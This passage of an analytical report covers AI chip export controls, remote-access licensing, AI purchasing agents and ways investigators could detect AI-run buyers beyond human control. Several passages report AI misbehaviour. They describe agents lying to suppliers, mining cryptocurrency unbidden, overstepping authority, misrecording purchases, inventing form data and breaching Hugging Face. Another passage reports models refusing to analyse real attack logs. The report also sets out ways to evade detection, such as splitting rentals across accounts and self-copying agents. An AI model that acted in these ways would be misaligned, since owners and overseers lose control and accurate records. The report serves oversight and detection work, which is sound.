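| Hao Global, Texas (December 2025) | $160 million | Hardware | Chips from a North Carolina supplier, labelled as adapter modules and computer servers |
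| Three men affiliated with the server maker Supermicro (March 2026) | $510 million | Hardware that reached China, out of $2.5 billion sold to an intermediary | Through the intermediary in Southeast Asia |
| Greg Lui, California (October 2026) | $300 million | Servers | Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur to China |

The four amounts add up to about $974 million, but they mix payments with the value of goods. For example, only $176 million of the Lui total moved by wire, and using that figure would reduce the sum to about $850 million. The Justice Department's announcement supports the $300 million, while the other three amounts come from Faisal. Most of the total is still an allegation, since only two of the eleven people charged have pleaded guilty.

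Faisal concludes that in each case the chips were bought legally and diverted further down the supply chain. That doesn't fit the Supermicro case well, because prosecutors charged people connected to the manufacturer. The conclusion also understates what some suppliers could have noticed. Janford Realtor had the name of an estate agency, which makes its order for 400 AI chips odd, and Hao Global had almost no business premises.

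It is less clear how investigators found the networks. In the Lui case, the FBI thanked partners in government and the private sector. A company may have supplied the first lead, or it may only have handed over sales records later. Faisal describes the routes in the other three cases but not how the investigations began. The Megaspeed investigation still has the best-documented start of any chip investigation, and officials say it came from monitoring possible diversion.

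Prosecutors have probably dealt with only a small part of the trade. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article in a paid newsletter about the chip industry, reports from its own data that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, uses 1.5 kilowatts and costs $30,000, that is about a million chips worth $30 billion. The four cases would then cover about 3% of the value. This isn't a detection rate, because officials may know about many chips without charging anyone. The newsletter's estimate is also much harder to check than an indictment, but even if it were several times too high, most of the trade would still be missing from these cases.

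Smuggled chips can also be found after they are installed. Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker, traced servers discovered in Shanghai to a customer in Malaysia but said it did not know how they had reached China. As with the missile parts, the manufacturer's records went no further than its own customer.

### Why renting was legal

Unlike missile parts, which the builder needs in the factory, AI chips can be used from another continent. The researcher Lennart Heim said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, about the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, that a company can build a data centre anywhere and connect to it remotely.

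American export law did not treat renting out computing power as an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the policy to a January 2009 opinion in which BIS concluded that its rules did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. BIS repeated this view in 2014. Cloud providers, which rent out computers in their data centres, could therefore serve customers without a licence even when shipping them the same chips would have required one.

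Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirms that advanced chips need a licence if they are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China. A Chinese firm's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence to receive the chips, but it could rent access to them from a nearby data centre without one.

Many companies rented computing power. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes more than $21 billion of investment by large cloud companies in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and expects much of the computing power to serve Chinese customers on contracts of five to seven years. It also reports that at least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state had sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries. *Remote Access Security Act*, a blog post by the data-centre contractor Introl, reports that INF Tech rented 2,300 of Nvidia's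 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent used a Japanese provider, Datasection, for 15,000 more under contracts worth $1.2 billion.

None of these customers had to hide their purchases. An open contract was cheaper and safer than smuggling, so a detector would have had few secret purchases of computing power to find in 2025.

### The remote-access rule

Since 19 November 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence to export or re-export advanced AI chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the seller knows that they will go to a data centre supplying "a significant volume of computing power" to certain companies. The rule applies to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. It also covers indirect access, so a data centre can't avoid it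 by selling through a reseller.

BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the purpose is to stop buyers getting around the limits on physical shipments. ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's current term for artificial intelligence.)

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for a significant volume, which is more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. To rate a chip, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second:

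*rating of one H100 = 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800*

*chips at the threshold = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760*

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) supports this conversion, since it equates 790,000,000 units with roughly 50,000 H100s, or about 15,800 units per chip. By Nvidia's published speeds, an older A100 rates about 5,000 units and a newer B200 about 36,000, so reaching the threshold takes about 2,400 A100s or 330 B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would total about seven times the threshold if each has the rating of a B200.

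A provider could try to stay under the threshold by spreading the chips over several sites, so the rule adds together the ratings of "linked data centres". Morrison Foerster defines these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider gives a Chinese company 400 H100s at one site and 500 at another, the sites' ratings are 6.3 million and 7.9 million. Neither site requires a licence by itself, but if they are linked, their total of 14.2 million means the provider needs one.

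It is less clear how to count several customers. Morrison Foerster describes computing power supplied to "companies", which suggests adding all the Chinese customers at a data centre together, while Wiley refers to "an entity". If each company has its own allowance, a buyer could divide its use among several apparently unrelated firms. If the allowance belongs to the data centre, the buyer would have to divide its use among data centres that aren't linked. Morrison Foerster advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and the method of adding up sites. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

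If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold after its chips are installed, its owner or operator also needs a licence for the change of use. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS will decide applications case by case.

The same rule requires a licence for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. An analyst could learn from these reports and licence applications which data centres exist and who owns them, information that customs records often lack.

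### What the rule leaves out

The threshold limits how many chips a customer can use but not how long the customer can use them. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in late 2024 that training its V3 model had taken about 2.8 million hours of chip time on the H800, a version of the H100 made for China. A customer with 760 H100s, at most a few chips over the threshold, could use that much chip time in about five months. The AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced, treated annual shipments of up to 26,900,000 units to one recipient as low-risk, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the new threshold, though the Diffusion Rule's limit applied to shipments and the new threshold applies to rental by Chinese companies.

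Commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or videos to show a customer, are also exempt. They can run on the same chips used to train language models, so a provider that grants the exemption has to know what its customer is computing. A customer with a real social media business would have a believable explanation for a very large rental.

Data centres inside the United States are another probable gap. The Carnegie Endowment noted in May that Chinese companies could rent chips there as well. The new licence applies when someone exports chips or transfers them abroad, so it does not seem to cover chips that an American company buys and installs at home. The Remote Access Security Act would treat some remote access as an export. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, but Nanos and colleagues still listed it as pending on 4 December.

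For an AI-run buyer, the largest omission is American companies. The licence requirement depends on where the customer or its parent has its headquarters, so it would not cover an AI-run company registered in Delaware with an American owner, whatever the company was computing.

### Checking a cloud customer

In a know-your-customer check, a seller verifies who a customer is and why it is buying. Banks have done this for decades, and the remote-access rule applies part of the practice to computing. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control from China and the other listed countries. A Commerce Department rule of January 2026 on sales of chips such as the H200 to China also requires the company receiving the chips to use "rigorous" checks to keep unauthorised parties from using them remotely.

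In 2023, the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim suggested that cloud providers should verify customers of any nationality who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of all foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could be used for cyberattacks.

A cloud provider has some advantages over a seller of gauges. It supplies computing power continuously, so it can question a customer again if their use changes, and it can cut them off. It also knows how many chips each account uses, when they run and how much data enters and leaves. But a provider that promises customers privacy usually doesn't inspect their data or programs, so it may find it easier to recognise a large training run than to learn what the model is for.

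The checks also have the weakness that TE Connectivity's distributors exploited. The provider verifies the company that signs the contract, but a different company may send in the work. A front company in Singapore would not make the arrangement lawful, because the rule covers computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, but the provider would still have to recognise that the customer was a front.

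### Dividing use among accounts

A customer can avoid attention by splitting a large rental into small ones, much as a money launderer splits a large deposit. Whether anyone would notice depends mainly on who can see all the rentals.

Suppose a provider questions any account that uses 100 or more H100s. A customer who wants 760 could open 95 accounts with eight chips each. None of them looks unusual, but 95 accounts form 4,465 pairs, and each pair is a chance to notice a shared payment card, an identical software setup or the same working hours. The number of pairs among *k* accounts is:

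*pairs = k(k − 1) ÷ 2*

If the provider's program detects only 2% of the true links among the 95 accounts, it will find about 89, enough to join many of those accounts into one conspicuous group. Suppose the provider also has 10,000 unrelated accounts, which form about 50 million pairs, and the program wrongly links one pair in a million. That adds about 50 false links, but they will be scattered among thousands of customers.

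A more careful customer would open eight accounts with 95 chips each. These form only 28 pairs, so the program would probably find one link or none. Lowering the limit for questions from 100 chips to 20 would force the customer to open at least 40 accounts, which form 780 pairs. A low limit can therefore help even if the provider learns little from the answers.

All these figures are invented, and the argument assumes that the accounts share something the provider can see and that one provider has them all. If the customer spreads the 95 accounts over 19 providers, with five at each, each provider can see only 10 pairs, and together they can see only 190 of the 4,465. The providers would have to compare customers to find the rest. They could compare identifiers without exchanging full files, as government agencies can, but competing companies have less reason to do so unless the law requires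 it.

The computing work itself can also link the accounts, because chips that train one model together have to exchange updates. For a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), one update at two bytes per parameter is 140 gigabytes, which takes 112 seconds to send over a ten-gigabit internet connection. If two providers' clusters exchanged an update after every ten-second training step, they would spend more than 90% of the time waiting.

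Since 2023, researchers have published methods that let separate clusters run for hundreds of training steps between data exchanges. With one exchange every 500 steps, the time spent waiting falls to about 2% of the total. The providers would then see a burst of about 140 gigabytes every 85 minutes, always between the same places. Encryption would hide the contents but not the size or timing. Backups can also produce regular bursts, so this pattern would be a reason to question the customer but wouldn't prove a hidden training run.

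Detection therefore looks fairly promising for a large training run, especially at a single provider, but unpromising for running already-trained models. Ninety-five accounts can each run their own copy of a model without exchanging anything. An AI-run organization that wanted more computing power to operate, rather than to train a new model, could easily split its use across accounts.

### Checking where a chip is

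Another way to find smuggled chips is to have each one prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored in the hardware. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the time for the round trip sets a maximum distance:

*maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2*

If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply in four milliseconds, the chip is within 400 kilometres of it, which is consistent with a data centre in southern Malaysia. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to reply. A smuggler can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away but can't make it seem closer without extracting its key. The check is easy to repeat, unlike a visit by one of BIS's few officers abroad.

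The main difficulty is getting the checks adopted. In May 2025, members of Congress introduced a bill, the Chip Security Act, that would require location verification for export-controlled chips. BIS's list of changes in the November rule does not include such a requirement. Chips already in China would be hard to cover, because their owners could keep them off the internet or refuse to install the software. If a chip stopped responding, though, the manufacturer would at least know which sale to investigate.

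Location checks don't show who is renting a chip. If a company in Shanghai rents a chip in Malaysia, the check will correctly show that the chip is in Malaysia.

### Where a chokepoint exists

The chokepoint becomes weaker as the purchase becomes smaller and easier to replace.

| Purchase | Chokepoint | Why | What a detector could use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster of several thousand linked chips | Strong at manufacture, moderate at resale or rental | Few chip makers, and few sites with enough power and fast connections | Sales records, licence applications, the provider's usage data |
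| Rental of a few hundred chips or fewer | Weak | Many providers, and often no licence requirement | Links between accounts, if providers compare them |
| Access to a model by subscription | Moderate for the most capable closed models, weak for others | Few companies sell the former, but anyone can download a published model and run it on rented chips | The seller's records of accounts and use |
| Payment accounts | Weak, but with a check at most sellers | Many banks and payment firms, most of which must identify their customers | Identity documents, payment records |
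| Web hosting, email and similar services | Almost none | Thousands of interchangeable sellers, many of which ask only for a working payment | Shared payment details, addresses and registration data |

The grade for training clusters is based on the assumption that the buyer needs the most advanced chips and needs them together. This is probably true of a company trying to match the leading AI developers, but less true of a buyer that can wait, since a smaller cluster can do the same work over a longer period.

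A company that sells access to its model can suspend an account within minutes because it keeps the product, whereas nobody can recall a server from Shanghai. But a suspended customer can start again with only another account and a way to pay. Payment accounts are therefore more useful to an investigator than their grade suggests, because a buyer that divides its computing among dozens of providers may still pay them all from the same few accounts.

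## What AI systems can already buy, and the traces they leave

In 2026, AI systems bought soft drinks, bread and electricity for real businesses. In most documented cases they paid from an account that belonged to a person or a company. Cryptocurrency is the main exception, because a program can control it without a bank checking anyone's identity. The payment method largely determines which records an investigator can find and who holds them.

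### Personal agents

A personal agent is a program that runs errands for one user. OpenAI calls its agents Dots, and *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December 2026 that Plus subscribers worldwide could use them. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager, and that American subscribers can use a feature called Wallet to complete purchases they have approved. Dots will soon get their own email addresses, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). A seller might then have the agent's address on file instead of the user's.

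Meta launched a similar agent, Muse, in September. Meta says users must approve each purchase, even after saving a shop and a payment method (GeekRadar, 2026, *Meta launches Muse in the UK*). Shopify has opened its checkout to Muse, while Amazon blocks it (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*). But a shop can block only the agents it recognises, and Rijo (2026), in *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp, US only*, suggests merchants may not be able to recognise Muse.

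The finance platform Aion launched an agent in November that pays a company's bills. No payment goes out until someone with approval rights signs in and approves it, according to AI AdValorem's *The AI Finance Desk* (2026).

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in AI commerce, reserves the term "autonomous financial agent" for software that spends money without a person approving each transaction. This definition excludes all three products as their makers describe them. But the approval step is part of the product, not the underlying AI model, so anyone who builds their own buying agent can leave it out.

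An owner can also approve a purchase without knowing what it will be. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded goods on behalf of the company's employees. One employee let an agent buy anything under $5 as a gift to itself, and the agent offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls.

### Small businesses run by AI

The best evidence on less supervised buying comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that lets AI agents run small businesses. The main accounts are Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), Landymore's *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), and Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026).

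| Business | What the agent did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Vend, phase two: shops in Anthropic's offices (2025) | Found suppliers, set prices, took orders | Checked every purchase, stocked the shelves | Few weeks at a loss by the end |
| Andon Market, a San Francisco shop (2026) | Chose the stock, hired two workers, dealt with vendors | Signed the lease, served customers | Budget fell from $100,000 to $60,000 in about five months |
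| Andon Café, Stockholm (2026) | Arranged electricity and permits, opened accounts with wholesalers | Prepared and served the food | $5,700 in sales and over $16,000 spent in the first weeks |
| Vendo, supplies for a *Fortune* conference (2026) | Took requests and ordered the goods | About 25 journalists tried to break it | Goods arrived just in time |

After the first phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave its shopkeeping agent, Claudius, better tools, including a web browser and a list of what each item had cost, and added a second agent as chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic thinks the business may have improved in spite of this manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and had many of the same weaknesses. Making Claudius check prices and delivery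 times before answering customers helped more than adding the manager did.

Claudius was still easy to mislead. One employee convinced it, without evidence, that a colleague had won a vote, and it announced that the colleague was now the chief executive. Vendo did better on a similar test in 2026, rejecting a forged letter on hotel letterhead that described a request as officially approved and refusing to buy firearms or marijuana. That was only one trial, and the testers were not trying to run a lasting fraud.

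The café's agent, Mona, placed orders with little trouble but often ordered the wrong things. It bought 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account that it also bought 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Andon's Hanna Petersson blamed the model's limited working memory, which lost old orders as it filled up.

Luna, the AI agent at Andon Labs' San Francisco shop, has a corporate credit card and can choose what to sell, but according to Moneywise, Andon's staff still approve significant purchases. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, says that its businesses have no human decision-makers, which is an overstatement for this shop.

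### Whether an agent can pay its own way

An AI system that earned enough to cover its costs could keep buying after its owner lost interest. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, express the condition roughly as follows:

*expected revenue ≥ cost of AI models + tools + computers + transaction fees + failed attempts*

The café does not appear to meet it. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of them the AI costs at least as much to run as the café earns in revenue. The café also has to pay for bread, wages and rent.

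But a café is a hard test because it needs staff and premises. An online business would have fewer costs, and the models are improving. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found only limited evidence that agents could support themselves for long periods, but they consider it a near-term possibility. A buyer with a wealthy owner does not need to make a profit, so the café's losses are weak evidence of whether an AI system could run purchasing for a government or a large company.

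### Where the law still requires a person

An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't hold a bank account or sign a lease in its own name. Andon's founders had to sign the lease for the San Francisco shop, and Andon Labs is the legal employer of the workers Luna hired. The Stockholm café's website names a registered company, Vectorview AB, as its operator, according to The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot*.

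*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains that a software agent can't simply become a customer of the traditional financial system. Somebody has to open the account and pass the bank's identity checks, and the person or institution behind the agent remains the legal party to what it does. In September Andon Labs released Pion, a platform that gives agents access to email, telephones and banking, but users still have to join a waiting list.

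Lawyers have debated whether a company could exist without human managers. Delaware requires every director of a corporation to be a natural person, and Britain requires at least one. American limited liability companies (LLCs) are more flexible. In the mid-2010s the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that someone could form an LLC, write an operating agreement that bound it to follow a program's decisions, and then withdraw as its last member, which would in effect leave the program in control of a legal person.

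The main objection is that legislators never intended this and courts would be unlikely to accept it. A uniform law that several states have adopted also dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. One suggested workaround is for two companies to own each other. Even if a court accepted such a company, a bank could refuse it an account because no human owned or controlled it.

For an investigator, a company whose human owner ignores what it does is probably a more pressing problem. It needs no new legal theory, and its paperwork would look like any other small firm's.

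### Cryptocurrency

Whoever holds the secret key to cryptocurrency controls it, and a program can hold a key as easily as a person can. Qu and colleagues expect self-funding agents to rely on cryptocurrency because such agents have no human identity to show a bank. Some model and cloud services already accept it, although a provider that checks its customers could still ask who was paying.

Some new payment methods need even less contact between buyer and seller. In one called x402, an agent requests data or computing power from a server, which returns a price and payment instructions. The agent pays and repeats the request. The buyer and seller don't need to arrange billing beforehand, so the seller may have no customer account for an investigator to examine.

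As of early 2026, Mao and colleagues describe the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payments company Stripe helped write, as the most mature of these methods and already in live use. They found early adoption of x402 but no widely used version of another method, AP2. They also cite an unaudited figure of more than $3 million in transactions between agents on one platform, which is very small compared with weapons procurement or the AI chip trade.

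Marino and Juels (2025) argue in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* that cryptocurrency makes harmful agents harder to trace and stop. Most cryptocurrencies have a public ledger that lists every payment under an address instead of a name, and nobody can reverse a completed payment. One agent trying to tip somebody $100 mistakenly sent tokens worth $450,000.

The same ledger can also help investigators, because it is permanent and they can read it without a court order. If an exchange identifies the owner of an address, investigators can look back through all the payments linked to that address. Identity checks are therefore important at exchanges and at the issuers of stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies tied to the value of ordinary money. Some issuers can also freeze funds. Marino and Juels warn that these checks vary in quality, and that the ledger may not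 show whether a person or a program made a payment.

### Records of a purchase

The table lists the records that each means of payment would normally create. How long they survive depends on the firm and the law.

| Means of payment | Records of the agent's activity | Records of the payment | Seller's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's account | The agent's provider may keep instructions and approvals | The bank or card company knows the account holder | The shop has a name, an order and usually an address, but may not know that an AI placed the order |
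| A company's account | The company has the agent's messages and notes; the model's provider may keep its requests | The bank has statements and identity documents for the people behind the company | The wholesaler has an account application, invoices and emails |
| Cryptocurrency | The operator may hold the only copy if the model runs on its own computers | The public ledger has addresses, amounts and times; an exchange may know a name | The seller may have only the payment and a web request |

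The people an agent hires are another source of evidence. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* describes how Mona advertised jobs on LinkedIn and Indeed and sent the baristas instructions through Slack, a workplace messaging service. The baristas displayed Mona's strangest purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf that customers could see. An employee who has never met a human manager can still describe what arrived, who delivered it and what the agent said it was for.

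An agent's own notes are less reliable. Vendo recorded items as bought when they were not. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote. A short message from Project Vend's chief executive compared revenue of $2,649.20 with a $15,000 target and gave the shortfall as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low.

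An agent may also give a seller false information without being told to. In an earlier Andon simulation of a vending business, an agent lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get a better deal. An investigator should therefore check an agent's messages and notes against bank statements, invoices and deliveries, as with a human buyer.

### Know Your Agent

"Know Your Agent" proposals would extend know-your-customer checks to software. Before dealing with an agent, a bank or seller would establish who is responsible for it and what that person has authorised it to do. Gong lists the idea among several ways to keep someone accountable, along with limits on the agent's authority and rules on who pays when something goes wrong.

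Suppose an agent wants to rent computing power for a design firm. It presents a digitally signed credential that names the firm and allows the agent to spend up to $2,000 a month on computing until the end of March. The provider confirms with the firm that the credential is genuine. If the agent later places a $5,000 order, the provider refuses the order and tells the firm.

This would be most useful when an agent has drifted from its owner's instructions, because the owner sets the limit and hears about attempts to exceed it. It would be less useful against an owner who wants to hide something, because they can authorise almost anything or pay somebody else to register the agent. The check also works only if sellers require it.

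In early 2026, the technology for such checks was less developed than payment technology. A proposed standard for the Ethereum blockchain, ERC-8004, would let others verify an agent's identity and let its owner set spending limits or withdraw its authority. Mao and colleagues found that it was still a draft with limited deployment.

### Resources that nobody authorised

The clearest example in Marino and Juels is an AI agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that began mining cryptocurrency (using computing power to earn money) without human instruction. They mention no purchase, front company or other intermediary.

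After an employee reported thefts from the shop, Claudius tried to hire that employee as a security officer for $10 an hour, which was below California's minimum wage. It backed down when another employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. Like the Alibaba case, this involved no layers of intermediaries, and Claudius made the offer openly in the company's Slack.

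## Testing each technique on an AI-run buyer

An investigator in a sanctions case usually knows who the likely buyer is and roughly what it needs, and can point to a law that forbids the sale. An AI-run organization, by contrast, may be unknown to the authorities, need the same computing power and web hosting as thousands of other companies, and break no rule by buying them. Being run by AI is not suspicious in itself either, since Lichtenberg describes AI-run shops and cafés that trade openly.

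The lack of a law forbidding the end use matters most. A seller who sees a red flag must ask questions because the answers might reveal a forbidden end use. If no end use is forbidden, the seller can ship the goods regardless of the answers. When an AI system has departed from its instructions, its owner may be the only person with a right to object.

Signs that an AI system is placing the orders will also become less useful as more honest companies use AI to buy. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 90% of covert AI-run buyers send machine-written enquiries at all hours. If the share of honest companies that do the same rises from 1% to 60%, the likelihood ratio falls from 90 to 1.5. A detector therefore has to look for concealment, or for purchases the owner did not authorise, rather than for AI.

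The closest published work is *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which is based on interviews with 14 specialists in fields such as nonproliferation and cybersecurity about how outsiders could detect an AI system beyond human control. Its ratings of 12 kinds of trace are expert judgements, not test results. The study excludes AI systems that people deliberately use to do harm, so it covers an organization whose AI has drifted out of human control, but not one whose owner tells the AI to hide the customer.

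### Orders and payments

An AI-run buyer has to place orders, so a seller can screen them. Many of BIS's general red flags depend on goods that look out of place, such as lasers for a bakery, but computing power suits almost any business. Reluctance to discuss the end use is also less likely to expose the buyer, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation immediately.

Screening could still catch an AI buyer that carelessly makes up its details. Bollinger and colleagues describe an experiment in which an AI agent had to publish an iPhone app. It made up a telephone number instead of asking its operators for the real one, and nobody noticed until researchers read the logs. A reseller that rang such a number would know something was wrong, but it might conclude that the customer was a front company when the agent had only been trying to finish a form.

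Cybersecurity specialists in the same study recommended looking for effort out of proportion to the goal. In purchasing, an example might be a two-person company that answers a one-line question with a 40-page compliance file. But the specialists were discussing cyberattacks, and an honest company using the same model could send the same file.

A change in the law would help more, because the remote-access rule doesn't cover American AI-run companies. Lawmakers could require large sellers of computing power to run the "Know Your Agent" checks described in the previous section.

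Payments leave better records than orders do, and banks keep them whether or not anybody is suspicious. It is hard to know which ones to examine. FinCEN treats a company's minimal internet presence as a sign that it is a shell, but an AI system can quickly write it a website. One investigator whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed found a complete lack of online traces "suspicious in itself". Others cautioned that AI systems can already help people construct false identities.

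How easily an investigator can trace an AI-run buyer's cryptocurrency payments depends largely on how the buyer organises its wallets. Qu and colleagues describe AI agents that copy themselves and either share one wallet or each control their own. If they share a wallet, identifying one address exposes all their payments. If each has its own, an investigator may have to start from the transfer that first funded each wallet. Qu and colleagues expect arrangements that include a shared wallet to appear early, because these arrangements let the developer collect some of the profit.

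Records could also reveal gradual drift in a large institution. Bollinger and colleagues suggest looking for spending that shifts towards fewer suppliers and for contracts that expand step by step. Human managers cause such changes too, so an analyst would need to know when the AI system took over purchasing and compare the records from before and after. Governments publish many of these records, but small private companies publish almost none.

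### Ships, satellites and leftover files

Customs data and ship tracking work only if the buyer imports hardware, since renting computing power leaves no declaration or voyage to examine.

One specialist interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* pointed out that satellites can photograph the construction of a large data centre. The images show the building and its cooling equipment but not the tenants, so an organization that rented 800 chips in an existing data centre would look the same from above as the previous customer.

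Tracing from recovered items has a closer equivalent. Instead of a chip in missile wreckage, investigators might find logs, access keys or program files left behind after an incident. A case from July 2026 shows how much investigators can learn from such evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of the company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Staff had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with AI.

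Hugging Face found the agent quickly but did not know whose it was. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure, which was ten days after the intrusion according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's own announcement publicly connected the agent to a company.

During the investigation, Hugging Face first gave the attack logs to two Anthropic models, but both refused to analyse them because the logs contained real attack commands. Staff then used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model. Investigators who rely on AI to read large volumes of evidence need to know beforehand that the model will analyse it.

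A model provider's request logs are the nearest equivalent of a chip maker's sales records. But some providers let business customers switch off logging, and no outside party keeps logs when a model runs on its user's own computers. A legal duty to retain logs would help only in the first case. Tracing also has to start from an incident, and an AI-run buyer that pays its bills and doesn't break into anything leaves no victim whose files investigators could examine.

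### Stings and pooled leads

An undercover supplier appeals to a buyer who can't get the goods elsewhere. Anyone can rent ordinary cloud computing, so an AI-run buyer that wants it has little need for such a supplier. If the purchase is legal, the undercover agents also have no offence to record.

A sting makes more sense if the buyer is trying to get something restricted, such as advanced chips for a forbidden customer. An AI agent might be an easier target than a human broker. Claudius accepted an employee's false claim about a vote, and an undercover seller could ask an agent the same question many times in different words. But Vendo rejected a forged letter. Prosecutors would also need a person or company to charge, and it would be harder to prove that the owner knew of the offence if only a program had read the messages.

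A more basic obstacle to combining leads is that no agency is clearly responsible for collecting them. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven warning signs for AI systems escaping control, including deception, scheming and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. A cloud company or bank might notice an AI system acquiring resources, but it couldn't tell whether the system's owner had authorised this. The owner would know what they had authorised, but might not know about the purchases.

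Anyone can submit a report to public databases of AI incidents, but no government or company has committed to investigating the reports. A cybersecurity practitioner also told Bollinger and colleagues that security teams don't record whether an attack involved AI, because knowing doesn't help them stop it. This leaves agencies without records of AI involvement to compare.

Most work on losing control of AI has focused on prevention. For example, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends better protection for model weights, the files needed to run a copy of a system elsewhere. Gruetzemacher (2026) finds very little work on what to do once a system is already operating outside human control, and proposes a framework for containing it, though somebody would have to find the system first.

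### Matching successor companies

Once investigators have found one AI-run company, they can look for others that share its phone number, payment account or software setup. AI agents may also share habits. An engineer who has worked with advanced models told Bollinger and colleagues that agents may prefer certain domain names and cloud providers, or leave traces such as misplaced emojis in routine system checks.

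These habits can mislead in the same way as a formation agent's address. Suppose 90% of successors have the old company's writing style because they run on the same model, but so do 30% of unrelated companies. The likelihood ratio is only 3. If 60% of successors but only 0.01% of unrelated companies repeat an odd error in the old company's delivery instructions, the ratio is 6,000. The error is good evidence because it comes from the organization's own instructions or memory rather than from a widely used model.

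Speed matters too. Qu and colleagues give a condition for a group of self-copying agents to survive:

*rate of starting new copies > rate at which others shut them down*

If each account opens another every 20 days on average, detectors have to close each one within 20 days on average to stop the number of accounts from growing. A cloud provider can act that quickly, but only after somebody has identified the account.

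The grades in the table assume a buyer that rents ordinary services and has a genuine human owner.

| Technique | Trace it needs, and who holds it | Usual error | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order screening | The enquiry and stated use; the seller | Approving a plausible order without learning who controls the agent | Transfers if a rule is changed (checks on who is responsible and how much the agent may spend) |
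| Payment searches | Transfers and account files; banks, exchanges and public ledgers | Treating unauthorised spending as normal bills | Transfers, mainly after another lead |
| Company registers | Owners and directors; the registrar | Assuming that the owner makes the decisions | Transfers for linking companies, not for learning who decides |
| Customs data and ship tracking | Declared goods or a voyage; customs services and data firms | Missing everything the buyer rents | Does not transfer |
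| Satellite images | A new building; image companies | Confusing a building's owner with its tenants | Does not transfer |
| Tracing recovered items | Logs, keys and files; the victim and the model provider | Stopping at an account that leads to nobody | Transfers if a rule is changed (providers keep logs) |
| Informants inside the organization | Knowledge of the real purpose; perhaps nobody | Believing an honest owner who doesn't know | Does not transfer |
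| Tips from outsiders | Odd orders or instructions; workers, resellers and banks | Reporting strange but harmless behaviour | Transfers |
| Stings | Willingness to break the law; the undercover seller | Finding no offence | Does not transfer, unless the goods are restricted |
| Pooled leads | The same identifier in several files; cloud, model and payment companies | Never comparing the files, or counting one fact twice | Transfers if a rule is changed (providers report large customers) |
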